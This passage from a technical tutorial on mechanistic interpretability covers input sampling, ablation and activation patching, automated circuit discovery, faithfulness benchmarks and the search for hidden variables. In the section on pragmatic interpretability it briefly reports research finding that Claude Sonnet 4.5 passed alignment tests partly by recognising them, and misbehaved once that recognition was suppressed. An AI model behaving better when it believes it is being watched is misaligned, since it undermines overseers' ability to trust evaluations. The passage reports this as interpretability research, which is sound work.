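A random sample of inputs is usually a poor basis for the later stages. Only about 16 in every 1,000 random strings of 20 brackets are balanced, and only one balanced string nests ten deep, so a random sample will almost never include it. It is better to draw a fixed number of inputs from each group, and from each nesting depth if depth might be one of the network's variables. Recording each group's natural frequency makes it possible to calculate the ordinary match accuracy later.

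Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect are also useful. The strings `()()` and `())(` contain the same brackets, but the second closes a bracket before opening it. The strings `(())` and `(()(` differ only in the last bracket, and the second leaves two brackets open but never closes one too early. If an activation changes within the first pair but not the second, it may carry information about order rather than count. In longer strings, the change should come near the end, because flipping an early bracket alters the depth at every later position. These pairs can later supply the base and source for interchange interventions.

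Candidate variables should be uncorrelated across the sample. In the weak contract's sample, 86% of the strings with equal counts also never close early, compared with 19% of the strings with unequal counts. A unit that responded to one test would therefore appear to respond to the other. If each of the four combinations of results on the two tests makes up a quarter of the sample, both figures are 50%.

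Such correlations can easily arise by accident. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets of 20 types in strings nested up to ten deep. They wanted to compare strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training with strings whose pattern was new, but the familiar patterns were much shorter. They therefore split the new patterns at a length of 32 to distinguish difficulty with new patterns from difficulty with long ones.

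For each run, a researcher should save the input, the raw output scores and the hidden state at every step, along with the exact copy of the network used. Saving the raw scores lets the researcher revisit the choice of output without rerunning the network. Networks of this size need little storage. For 40,000 strings of 20 steps each, the hidden states of a 32-unit network come to 25.6 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes.

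Some of the data must be set aside before any plotting, because the later stages fit coordinates to the recorded activations, and a fit can fail on new data. For example, Friedman and colleagues took the vectors that an attention head compares to compute its attention weights, and reduced them to the four main directions of variation in a sample of training strings. The simplified network's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns, but often differed on new ones, where the original was still almost perfect.

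A second simplification, which made each position attend to only one other, erred in the opposite direction. It was faithful to the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original predicted about 75% of the tested brackets correctly, and the simplified version did slightly better. A textbook program, which is correct at any depth, would match the original on only about 75% of those predictions.

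The set-aside data also has to be large enough to test the tolerance. A program that disagrees with the network on 1% of a group has a 5% chance of passing 299 random tests without a mismatch. Showing 99% agreement with 95% confidence therefore takes at least about 299 tests per group, if none of them mismatch. With 1,000 tests, up to four mismatches are acceptable at the same confidence level. A researcher who revises the program after seeing these results needs fresh data to test it again, so it helps to seal several batches at the start.

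### What behaviour alone can recover

Careful recording of inputs and outputs may sometimes make opening the network unnecessary. Using inputs and outputs alone, *IReEn* (2022) found an approximately equivalent program in 78% of cases on a dataset of short programs in the teaching language Karel. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) set a harder problem in which the learner cannot choose the inputs freely.

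The targets are 75 game-playing programs written by language models, 15 for each of five games, including poker and a contest between snakes. Most are between about 50 and 450 lines long. The learner, also a language model, watches a target play and has to write a program that makes the same moves. It has five rounds, each with 20 recorded matches and up to 30 editing steps. In the active version, the learner can also write up to five opponents per round to push the target into situations that reveal how it plays, but it cannot place the target in a situation directly.

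The score is the average distance between the moves of the two programs on held-out matches, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different or invalid. The measure is graded, so a bet of 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a smaller error than folding. Rahmani and colleagues then calculate how much of the initial distance the learner has closed:

Δ = 1 − D_min / D_0

D_0 is the distance for the simple program that every learner starts from, and D_min is the lowest distance in any round. If a learner starts at 0.50 and reaches 0.14, it has closed 72% of the initial distance.

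Among the twelve models that Rahmani and colleagues compared, GPT-5 closed the most distance, 71.9%, and GPT-oss-120b the least, 33.8%. Complete recovery was rare. Even the configuration that came closest to it most often closed at least 99% of the distance for only 7 of the 75 targets. These scores depend partly on the tools around the model. GPT-5.5 reduced its average distance from 0.15 to 0.08 when it had a different coding tool and more reasoning effort. Using the best round instead of the last also raises the scores, since between 16% and 55% of targets, depending on the model, ended with a worse program than an earlier round had produced.

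Designed experiments helped less than one might expect. Rahmani and colleagues compared four models with and without them, and report these average distances, where lower is better:

| Model | With designed opponents | Observation only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Only DeepSeek v4 Pro gained much. GPT-5's gain may be noise, because it is small compared with the variation between targets and each model attempted each target only once. Rahmani and colleagues count improvements in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but their table shows that five got worse. The largest loss was in the snake game, where GPT-5.4-mini's distance rose from 0.21 to 0.32.

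The quality of the experiments probably explains some of this. GPT-5 wrote a snake that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that matches would last longer and produce more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Likewise, when recording a network, extra inputs help only if they distinguish between hypotheses that fit the existing data equally well.

Raw match records also worked better than written summaries in most games. When GPT-5.4-mini received summaries instead of the records, its average distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35.

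Unlike a trained network, each target in RevengeBench is itself a program, so a readable program certainly exists. Even so, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a recovered program may be only one of many that fit the matches, and their score does not test whether it computes moves in the same way as the target. Still, in four of the games, challengers that could read a recovered program won more often than those that knew only the rules, though less often than those with the target's actual code.

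### Fitting the task instead of the network

A program derived from a network's internals may still not describe that network. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of very small networks. One of them, with 432 parameters and 16 hidden units, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out approximately what five of the hidden units compute. Several of them track the largest number seen so far, leaving out one input. ARC then extended this idea to all ten inputs and built a different network by hand, with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy.

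The hand-built network is easier to understand and better at the task than the trained one, but it doesn't explain how the trained one works. ARC did not find a correspondence between most of the hidden units in the two networks. Their accuracies imply that they disagree on at least 3.7% of inputs, and on at most 5.7%, which would happen if they never err on the same input. Their match accuracy is therefore at least 94.3%, enough to pass a contract with a 90% tolerance. Higher accuracy than the original network is a warning sign that a program may not describe what that network does.

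### Complete explanations or useful ones

ARC does not claim to understand the 432-parameter network, because its standard is much stricter than a match. An explanation must let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, without sampling its answers. ARC managed this for a network with ten parameters, deriving an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. To count as full understanding, the explanation must also rely on no more coincidence, measured in bits, than the amount of selection that training applied. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

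Late in 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about whether to pursue anything like this. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team was disappointed with progress and listed several obstacles, including self-repair. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the experiment's result misleading.

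The DeepMind team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted this direction, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The intervention worked even though their understanding of the model was very incomplete. The DeepMind team therefore wants to judge explanations by measurable results on tasks that stand in for a real goal. It also regrets spending much of 2024 reducing one technique's approximation error without knowing what a given error meant in practice.

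Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself rather than his team. He argues that mechanistic understanding can separate hypotheses that predict the same outward behaviour, and that it is more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give warning before a method stops working. He also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest available measures, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. A circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while his group's recent circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the recent circuits come from models trained to be easier to interpret, which makes the comparison less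 direct.

One respondent to Gao argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even answering a single question confidently would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The respondent adds that the smaller goal of merely more robust answers is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing that improving a metric is different from learning how a model works, and that a field that rewards better metrics will gradually stop trying to learn how models work.

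ARC's difficulty with 432 parameters supports DeepMind's judgement about what is feasible now, at least under so strict a standard. The Sonnet result succeeded in changing the model's behaviour but left its computation largely unexplained. The sensible way to make the task more modest is to narrow the range of inputs that the surrogate program covers. A program that predicts a network's answers, mistakes and responses to intervention on one narrow family of strings explains something about the network, provided that its contract specifies which strings the family includes. This is compatible with DeepMind's position, which accepts a falsifiable prediction drawn from an explanation as a valid test of understanding.

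## Perturbing the network to find which parts matter

Recorded activations can't show whether the network uses the information in them, so a researcher changes one part during a run and checks whether the output changes. A part can be a single unit, an attention head, an MLP, or a connection between two of these. Repeating this test across the network narrows the network down to a circuit, so there are far fewer activations to explain in the later stages.

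### Choosing a replacement value

An ablation must replace the value it removes with another. Zero is the simplest choice, and it tests what the network loses when a part contributes nothing. But zero isn't necessarily neutral. If a unit's recorded activations all lie between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 gives later layers an input they have never received, and that alone may change the output.

Mean ablation replaces a part's activation with its average over a set of inputs, which keeps what is the same for all of them and removes what varies. Resampling ablation copies the activation from a run on another input, so it removes only what differs between the two. In the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", changing the second "John" to "Sue" gives an input where no name appears twice. A head that responds to the repeated name will probably have a different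 activation on that input, while a head that only signals that some name comes next may not.

What the experiment tests therefore depends on the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) suggests zero ablation for a circuit that should include the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and mean ablation for one that only has to pick the right name. All three kinds of ablation require one run per part for each input, plus the runs that supply the replacement values.

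### Removing a part and restoring it

Activation patching is another name for an interchange intervention. Replacing a part's value in the clean run (the original sentence) with its value from the corrupted run (the sentence with "Sue") tests whether the part is necessary for the behaviour. Putting the part's clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the part is enough to restore the behaviour.

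The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose heads A and B each write 3 into a shared sum when a name repeats, and 0 otherwise. The score is the model's preference for "Mary" over "John":

```
s = A + B
score = ReLU(s - 1) - ReLU(s - 2)
```

The score is 0 until s reaches 1, climbs to 1 at s = 2, and then stays there.

| Run | A | B | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
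| Clean, A corrupted | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Clean, B corrupted | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Clean, both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, A restored | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Corrupted, B restored | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. A researcher who ablates one part at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither head matters. Restoring either head in the corrupted run immediately shows that it matters.

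Restoring has the opposite weakness, because it can miss heads that the model needs together. If the score started to climb only at s = 4, the model would need both heads. Corrupting either would then reduce the score to 0, but restoring just one would leave s at 3 and the score at 0. Both tests are therefore worth running.

Barez and colleagues turn these ideas into two scores for a set of parts S, where M is the average score on the task:

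necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(full network)

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(full network)

In the original example, A alone has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, while A and B together have 1 for both. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with random sets of parts of the same size. They also warn that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

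Ablating every pair would expose A and B, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for this work, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 groups of three. Scores for single parts can't replace these tests. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of changing two connections into the same component isn't generally the sum of their separate effects. In the example, the separate effects add up to 0, but the joint effect is −1.

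### Single connections and gradient estimates

Patching a whole head changes what every later component receives from it. To find out which of those components matter, a researcher can patch a single connection. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the researcher can replace one term of the sum for one later component and leave the others unchanged. This requires a separate run for each connection, and GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 of them. Isolating complete paths from input to output is more precise still, but Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

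Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It computes the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each activation, and multiplies it by the change that a patch would make:

estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

A backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all parts together. These are the costs for one pair of inputs in GPT-2 Small:

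| Method | Question | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt each head and MLP in the clean run | Does the behaviour need this part? | 158 runs |
| Restore each head and MLP in the corrupted run | Is this part enough to bring the behaviour back? | 158 runs |
| Patch each connection | Does this part matter through this one reader? | 32,000 runs |
| Attribution patching | Roughly what would each of these patches do? | 2 runs and 1 backward pass |
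| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | The same, averaging the slope between the two inputs | About 5 runs and 5 backward passes |

For 1,000 pairs, patching every connection takes about 32 million runs, while attribution patching takes 2,000 runs and 1,000 backward passes.

The estimate fails when the slope changes between the old activation and the new one. In the two-head example, the score is flat at both s = 6 and s = 0, so attribution patching gives both heads an effect of zero whichever run it starts from. Integrated gradients do better because they use the average slope between the two activations. As s moves from 0 to 6, the slope is 1 for a sixth of the way and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 1/6. Multiplying this by each head's change of 3 gives both heads an effect of 0.5.

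Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examine this error in general. Its leading term is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H holds the second derivatives of the score. If the score is a² and a patch moves a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The slope at 1 is 2, so the slope-based estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. Adding the correction, ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, gives the true effect.

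Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the first estimate. Here it is 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. Earlier remedies used only the curvature of the patched unit's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between that curvature and the curvature of the whole network. Using the unit's curvature as a correction produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

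Computing the correction term takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They propose correcting only the parts with a bad reliability score. Computing that score already produces the one-step correction, so this saves compute mainly when the flagged parts need several steps or an exact patch. The one-step correction also fails on the two-head example, where the second derivatives are zero at both ends.

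### Searching for a circuit automatically

Early circuit researchers chose their patching experiments by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output:

```
circuit = all connections
for each component, from the output back to the input:
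    for each connection into that component:
        trial = circuit without this connection
        if distance(trial) - distance(circuit) < threshold:
            circuit = trial
return circuit
```

Connections outside the circuit carry activations from the corrupted run. The distance is the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full network's. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

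One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC tests each connection with the earlier removals still in force, so in the two-head example it removes whichever of A and B it tests first and keeps the other. Either result is a sufficient circuit, but it omits half of the mechanism, and the order of testing determines which half. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results on a real network.

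Another approach trains a gate g for each part or connection:

activation = g × clean value + (1 − g) × corrupted value

Training adjusts the gates to keep the output close to the original while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards zero. The network's own weights stay fixed. After training, the researcher rounds every gate to 0 or 1. This method evaluates many parts together, but rounding can break the circuit. In the two-head example, gates of 1/3 on both heads give s = 2 and a perfect score, at a lower penalty than one fully open gate. Rounding then closes both gates and destroys the behaviour, so the researcher should always test the rounded circuit. Barez and colleagues report that trained gates usually find smaller circuits than other methods, but that the results depend on chance and on settings such as the learning rate.

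### How current methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for these methods. It measures how much of the network's behaviour a circuit C preserves when everything outside it takes values from a corrupted run:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the score difference between two answers, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If the full network scores 3, the circuit 2 and the ablated network −1, the faithfulness is 3/4.

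Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The score is the average gap between their faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) added results from a competition on the same benchmark, including the last two rows below. The "names" task is the Mary and John task.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
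|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Trained gates | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
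| Average of gradient methods and trained gates | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Connections with a stable sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Exact patching does badly on Qwen-2.5, even though many of the other scores in the table approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Choosing whole parts instead of individual connections does badly because including a part brings in all its outgoing connections.

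The method in the last row repeats the scoring on resampled training data and drops connections that sometimes help and sometimes hurt. It works well in these three columns, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 it did worse than plain attribution patching, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead replaces the gradient with RelP, another rule for passing credit backwards, and reports that RelP works well for connections in Llama 3.1.

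These averages barely reflect how well a method does on very small circuits. Under the benchmark's formula, a method would still score about 0.01 if its circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the connections and everything with 2% or more. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 320 connections, nearly five times as many as ACDC kept for the task with dates. For a short program, it is more useful to look directly at the faithfulness of the smallest circuits.

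The benchmark's second score is higher for circuits that outperform the full network. By this measure, the combination of gradient methods and gates reached an average faithfulness of 2.43 on GPT-2 Small. Such a circuit leaves out parts that lower the network's performance, so it is a poor starting point for a program that has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

High faithfulness doesn't prove that a method found the right circuit. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so they tested methods on transformers trained to preserve a known one. A graph-based predictor trained on other such circuits ranked a true connection above a false one with a median probability of 0.946, which was competitive with existing methods. Its accuracy on ordinary transformers is unknown.

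### The same circuit can score 87% or over 100%

Miller and colleagues re-examined a well-known circuit for the names task in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers had reported that it preserved 87% of the model's preference for the correct name. To measure this, they had replaced the outputs of whole heads with mean values at every word position except those the circuit specified.

Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially, and the median was well over 100% when connections were ablated only at specified positions. This is awkward because the discoverers had described their circuit in terms of connections and positions. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower with ablation at every position than at specified ones. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, each of which had used a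 different procedure.

The score even depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model scores the correct name 4 points above the wrong one on one sentence and 0.1 above it on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Averaging the two sentences' percentages gives (75% + 1,000%) / 2, or 538%. On the real circuit, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

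The replacement value can also change the task. For example, in a circuit for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, ablating the whole model with mean values reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling reduced it to 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer.

Several later proposals address parts of this problem. MIB fixes the pairs of inputs and tests many circuit sizes, so that one threshold doesn't decide the result. Barez and colleagues describe a newer faithfulness score that stays between 0 and 1, and recommend checking whether a circuit survives changes in random seeds, settings and wording. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) checks that its score tracks the behaviour of interest before using it to look for a circuit. None of these proposals stops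 the choice of ablation from affecting the result. In MIB, methods that used resampled values beat those that used averages, but the benchmark also tests circuits with resampled values, which gives the resampling methods an advantage.

### Misleading results and how to spot them

An ablation can push the network into a state it never reaches on its own. In the hand-built adder, replacing x with its average moves the state away from all four clusters. Resampling one number at a time can cause the same problem. Taking x from cluster K and y from cluster M gives (0.3, 1.1), which belongs to no cluster. Researchers can catch this by comparing the patched state with the recorded ones. A conclusion about whether a part matters is also suspect if it changes with the replacement value.

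Backup parts are harder to find than the two heads that were always active. Suppose a main head writes 3 when a name repeats, and a backup writes 3 only if the main head's output is missing. Ablating either one leaves the score at 1. Restoring the backup's clean value in a corrupted run does nothing, because that value is 0. To find backups, researchers can look for a part whose activation changes when they ablate another. If they hold the backup at its usual 0 while ablating the main head, the score falls to 0, which confirms that the backup was compensating.

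A head's effects can also cancel out across examples. A head that always favours the first name in a sentence might add 2 points when that name is correct and subtract 2 when it is wrong. If each case makes up half the data, the head's average effect is zero. Reporting effects separately for each group in the behavioural contract reveals both effects. If the head were dropped because its effect changes sign, the program could not reproduce the errors the head causes.

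Parts that oppose the right answer are easy to miss even when their effects are consistent. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the names task, it missed such heads when scoring by the preference for the correct name, and found them only at very low thresholds when scoring by KL divergence. A score well over 100% suggests that a circuit is missing parts like these.

Resampling can't detect a part that has the same activation on both inputs. Miller and colleagues give an example from a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the letters' positions to an attention head, and these positions are the same for every input. Resampling therefore puts the same information back, while zero ablation removes it and breaks the calculation.

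ACDC had appeared to do badly on this network because the target circuit came from zero ablation, whereas ACDC had used resampling. When the target circuit was also based on resampling, ACDC and the two other methods tested recovered it perfectly. If zeroing a part harms the network's performance and resampling it doesn't, the part may hold a constant that the program needs, or zero may be an abnormal value for it. Inputs that make the suspected constant vary, such as sentences of different lengths, can help distinguish these explanations.

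### What to hand on

The next stage needs the list of parts and connections in the circuit, and their activations on all the inputs recorded for the contract. It also needs the conditions under which the circuit passed its tests: the input pairs, the replacement values, the score, and the necessity and sufficiency for each group of inputs. Parts that seemed constant should stay on the list with a note, as should any that compensate for one another.

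In the two-head example, both heads carry the same variable, whether a name repeats. If the next stage received only A, it might assign the variable to A alone. Under that program, copying A's value from the corrupted run into the clean one should switch the behaviour off, but B would keep the score at 1. The program would fail the test even if its rule was correct.

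## Finding the variables the network computes with

A circuit leaves fewer activations to explain, but they are rarely the algorithm's variables. In the hand-built adder, neither hidden number was the carry, and in the two-head example, both activations held the same variable. The researcher therefore looks for coordinates that behave like a program's variables.

### The same computation in different coordinates

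This program outputs the sum of its two most recent inputs:

```
before = now
now = x
output = now + before
```

A recurrent network could do the same job with these invented weights:

```
new_u = u - v + 3*x
new_v = u - v + 2*x
output = 2*new_v - new_u
```

If everything starts at zero, the inputs 4, 1 and 5 give:

| Input | `now`, `before` | u, v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 0 | 12, 8 | 4 |
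| 1 | 1, 4 | 7, 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5, 1 | 16, 11 | 6 |

At every step, u equals 3·now + before and v equals 2·now + before. The network stores both of the program's variables, but each unit holds a mixture of them.

Infinitely many other mixtures would work as well. Michaud and colleagues give the general rule for a recurrent network with an affine update, meaning matrix multiplications plus a constant:

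h_i = W h_{i−1} + V x_i + b  and  y_i = G(U h_i + c)

G stands for whatever function turns the result into an output. Take any invertible matrix A, replace the state h with h′ = Ah, and change the weights to compensate:

W′ = AWA⁻¹,  V′ = AV,  b′ = Ab,  U′ = UA⁻¹

The new state obeys an update of the same form:

h′_i = A(W h_{i−1} + V x_i + b) = AWA⁻¹(A h_{i−1}) + AV x_i + Ab = W′h′_{i−1} + V′x_i + b′

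The output stays the same because U′h′ = UA⁻¹Ah = Uh. In the example, A has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 1).

No test of inputs and outputs can reveal A. Michaud and colleagues explain that random initialisation in effect applies a random transformation of this kind, so the weights of even a minimal network typically look random.

Nonlinear units restrict this freedom. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so in general the next layer can compensate only for reordering the units or multiplying each by a positive number. In the hand-built adder, the three ReLU units therefore have preferred axes, while x and y do not, because linear operations both write and read them. Similarly, the neurons inside a transformer's MLP have preferred axes, but the vector that passes from layer to layer does not. Units with preferred axes can still be hard to interpret. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number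 in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a neuron in ResNet50, an image classifier, that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

### Undoing the random transformation

Since all these networks behave identically, a researcher is free to study the simplest one. Michaud and colleagues automate the choice with five steps, which bring the network into a normal form:

1. **Whitening.** The program collects the hidden states from the training data and computes their covariance matrix C (without subtracting the mean). It then replaces h with C^(−1/2)h, which gives the states the same spread in every direction. This only makes the next step numerically stable.

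2. **Jordan normal form.** This step looks for coordinates that don't interact, so that the update multiplies each one by a constant and adds the input's contribution. The example has no such coordinates. It forgets an input completely after two steps, and multiplying by a constant can't achieve that unless the constant is 0, in which case the network would forget after one. Jordan normal form therefore also lets one coordinate receive another's old value, as `before` receives the old value of `now`.

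3. **Toeplitz.** The second step leaves some choice. The quantity before + 5·now would serve as well as `before`, because it also receives the old value of `now`, plus five times the input. The program uses a matrix with the same number along each diagonal to make the input weights V as simple as possible, which here removes the extra 5·now.

4. **De-bias.** If the network stored before + 7, the 7 would never affect a later state, because the update doesn't read `before`. The program removes such constants and adjusts the output's constant to match.

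5. **Quantization.** The program rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

The second and third steps require an affine update, so they can't simplify the ReLU network that learned binary addition. For that network, Michaud and colleagues relied on the positions of the hidden states.

### Clusters and lattices

Discrete tasks often produce discrete patterns in the hidden state, and those patterns remain under any change of basis. If the states form 2ᵇ clusters, they may represent b bits. Trying all 24 labellings of the clusters took little compute for the two bits of binary addition, but three bits have 40,320 labellings and four have about 21 trillion, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

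Integers produce a lattice, a regular grid that the network may have stretched or slanted. In one dimension, suppose the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. All of them are multiples of 1.5, and no larger number divides them all, so the spacing is 1.5. Taking 0.2 as the offset gives

1.7 = 1.5 × 1 + 0.2
3.2 = 1.5 × 2 + 0.2
6.2 = 1.5 × 4 + 0.2
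7.7 = 1.5 × 5 + 0.2

The states encode 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 never occurred in the data, but the method doesn't need it.

An offset of 1.7 would fit equally well and give 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the integers could also run in the opposite direction. If only even numbers had occurred, the finder would report half of each number. Noise is a more practical problem, because gaps of 1.49 and 3.02 have a greatest common divisor of 0.01, and a grid that fine fits any set of points. The finder needs a tolerance for error, and its answer means little unless the spacing is much larger than the noise.

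In several dimensions, the finder looks for a matrix A and an offset b such that every state is h = Ak + b, where k is a list of integers. It compares the volumes of cells spanned by the recorded points, much as the one-dimensional version compares gaps. If the update is affine, Michaud and colleagues read the grid directly from the weights. In the example network, the two sides of a grid cell are V′ = (3, 2), which is how far the state moves when the current input rises by 1, and W′V′ = (1, 1), which is what that movement becomes one step later.

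Another cell of the same grid has sides (2, 1) and (1, 1), which also reach every point. With this cell, the variables are `now` and the total of the last two inputs, instead of `now` and `before`. A program that uses this pair is just as correct, so the later search for short code picks which variables to use.

### Principal components and probes

Many networks have neither clusters nor a lattice. A common first step is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the recorded states vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. It needs no labels and can reduce thousands of activations to a few coordinates that can be plotted.

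However, the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the ones the algorithm needs. Suppose the inputs to the example network are independent and equally spread. The first component is then about 3.6·now + 1.4·before, and it accounts for 99.6% of the variance. But it has almost the same value when `now` is 5 and `before` is 0 as when `now` is 0 and `before` is 13. If the next input is 0, the network outputs 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. The first component alone therefore lacks closure, and the missing information is in the second component, which accounts for only 0.4% of the variance.

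A linear probe tests a guess about the variable. The researcher labels each recorded state with the value of, say, `now`, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the labels. In the example, the probe would find u − v, which predicts `now` without error. Probes take little compute, but they only test variables that a researcher thinks to label. Networks trained on modular addition can compute with sines and cosines, which few people would guess.

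A probe's success is also weak evidence about which variables the algorithm uses. In the example, probes for now − before or for 7·now + 2·before would be just as accurate.

### Readable variables and used ones

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) distinguishes between showing with a probe that information is present and making the causal claim that the network uses it. In the example network, a probe can read `before` from the state at every step, but the update uses only u − v, which is `now`. Once the network has written its current output, changing `before` alone has no effect on anything it does later.

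To claim that the network uses a readable variable, a researcher has to intervene on that variable. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) uses a simple intervention, zeroing neurons that appear to carry programming constructs such as Python's "try" and "lambda". At positions where the construct determines the next word or symbol, zeroing these neurons at the end of training raised the model's prediction error more than zeroing random sets of the same size for 14 of 16 constructs. The median difference in error was 0.40 nats, up from 0.06 early in training. This is evidence that the neurons matter to the prediction, but zeroing can't show which variable they hold.

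### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search looks for directions in the activations that make interchange interventions succeed. This method produced the learned rotation with which Geiger and colleagues found the variables of their shape-pairs network. It works as follows:

1. The researcher picks a variable in a candidate program, a place in the network, and the number of directions, r.
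2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the program runs with the source's value of the variable swapped in. Its answers are the targets.
3. The search starts with r random perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the rows of a matrix A.
4. The network runs on both inputs. The base state keeps everything except its components along these directions, which now come from the source: h_new = πh_source + (I − π)h_base, where π = AᵀA.
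5. The base run continues from the new state. The search compares its output with the target and adjusts A by gradient descent, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
6. The researcher measures interchange accuracy on pairs that the search has not used.

In the example, suppose the base inputs are 4 and 1 and the source inputs are 2 and 3. These lead to the states (7, 6) and (11, 8), respectively. Replacing the base value of `now` with the source value should change it from 1 to 3. If the next input is 5, the program's next output then rises from 6 to 8.

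| What the researcher swaps | State after the swap | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (7, 6) | 6 |
| u | (11, 6) | 10 |
| v | (7, 8) | 4 |
| The component along (1, −1) | (8, 5) | 8 |

Swapping either unit alone fails, but swapping along the direction (1, −1) gives the right answer. Ablating one unit at a time would have shown that both units matter, but not what they encode.

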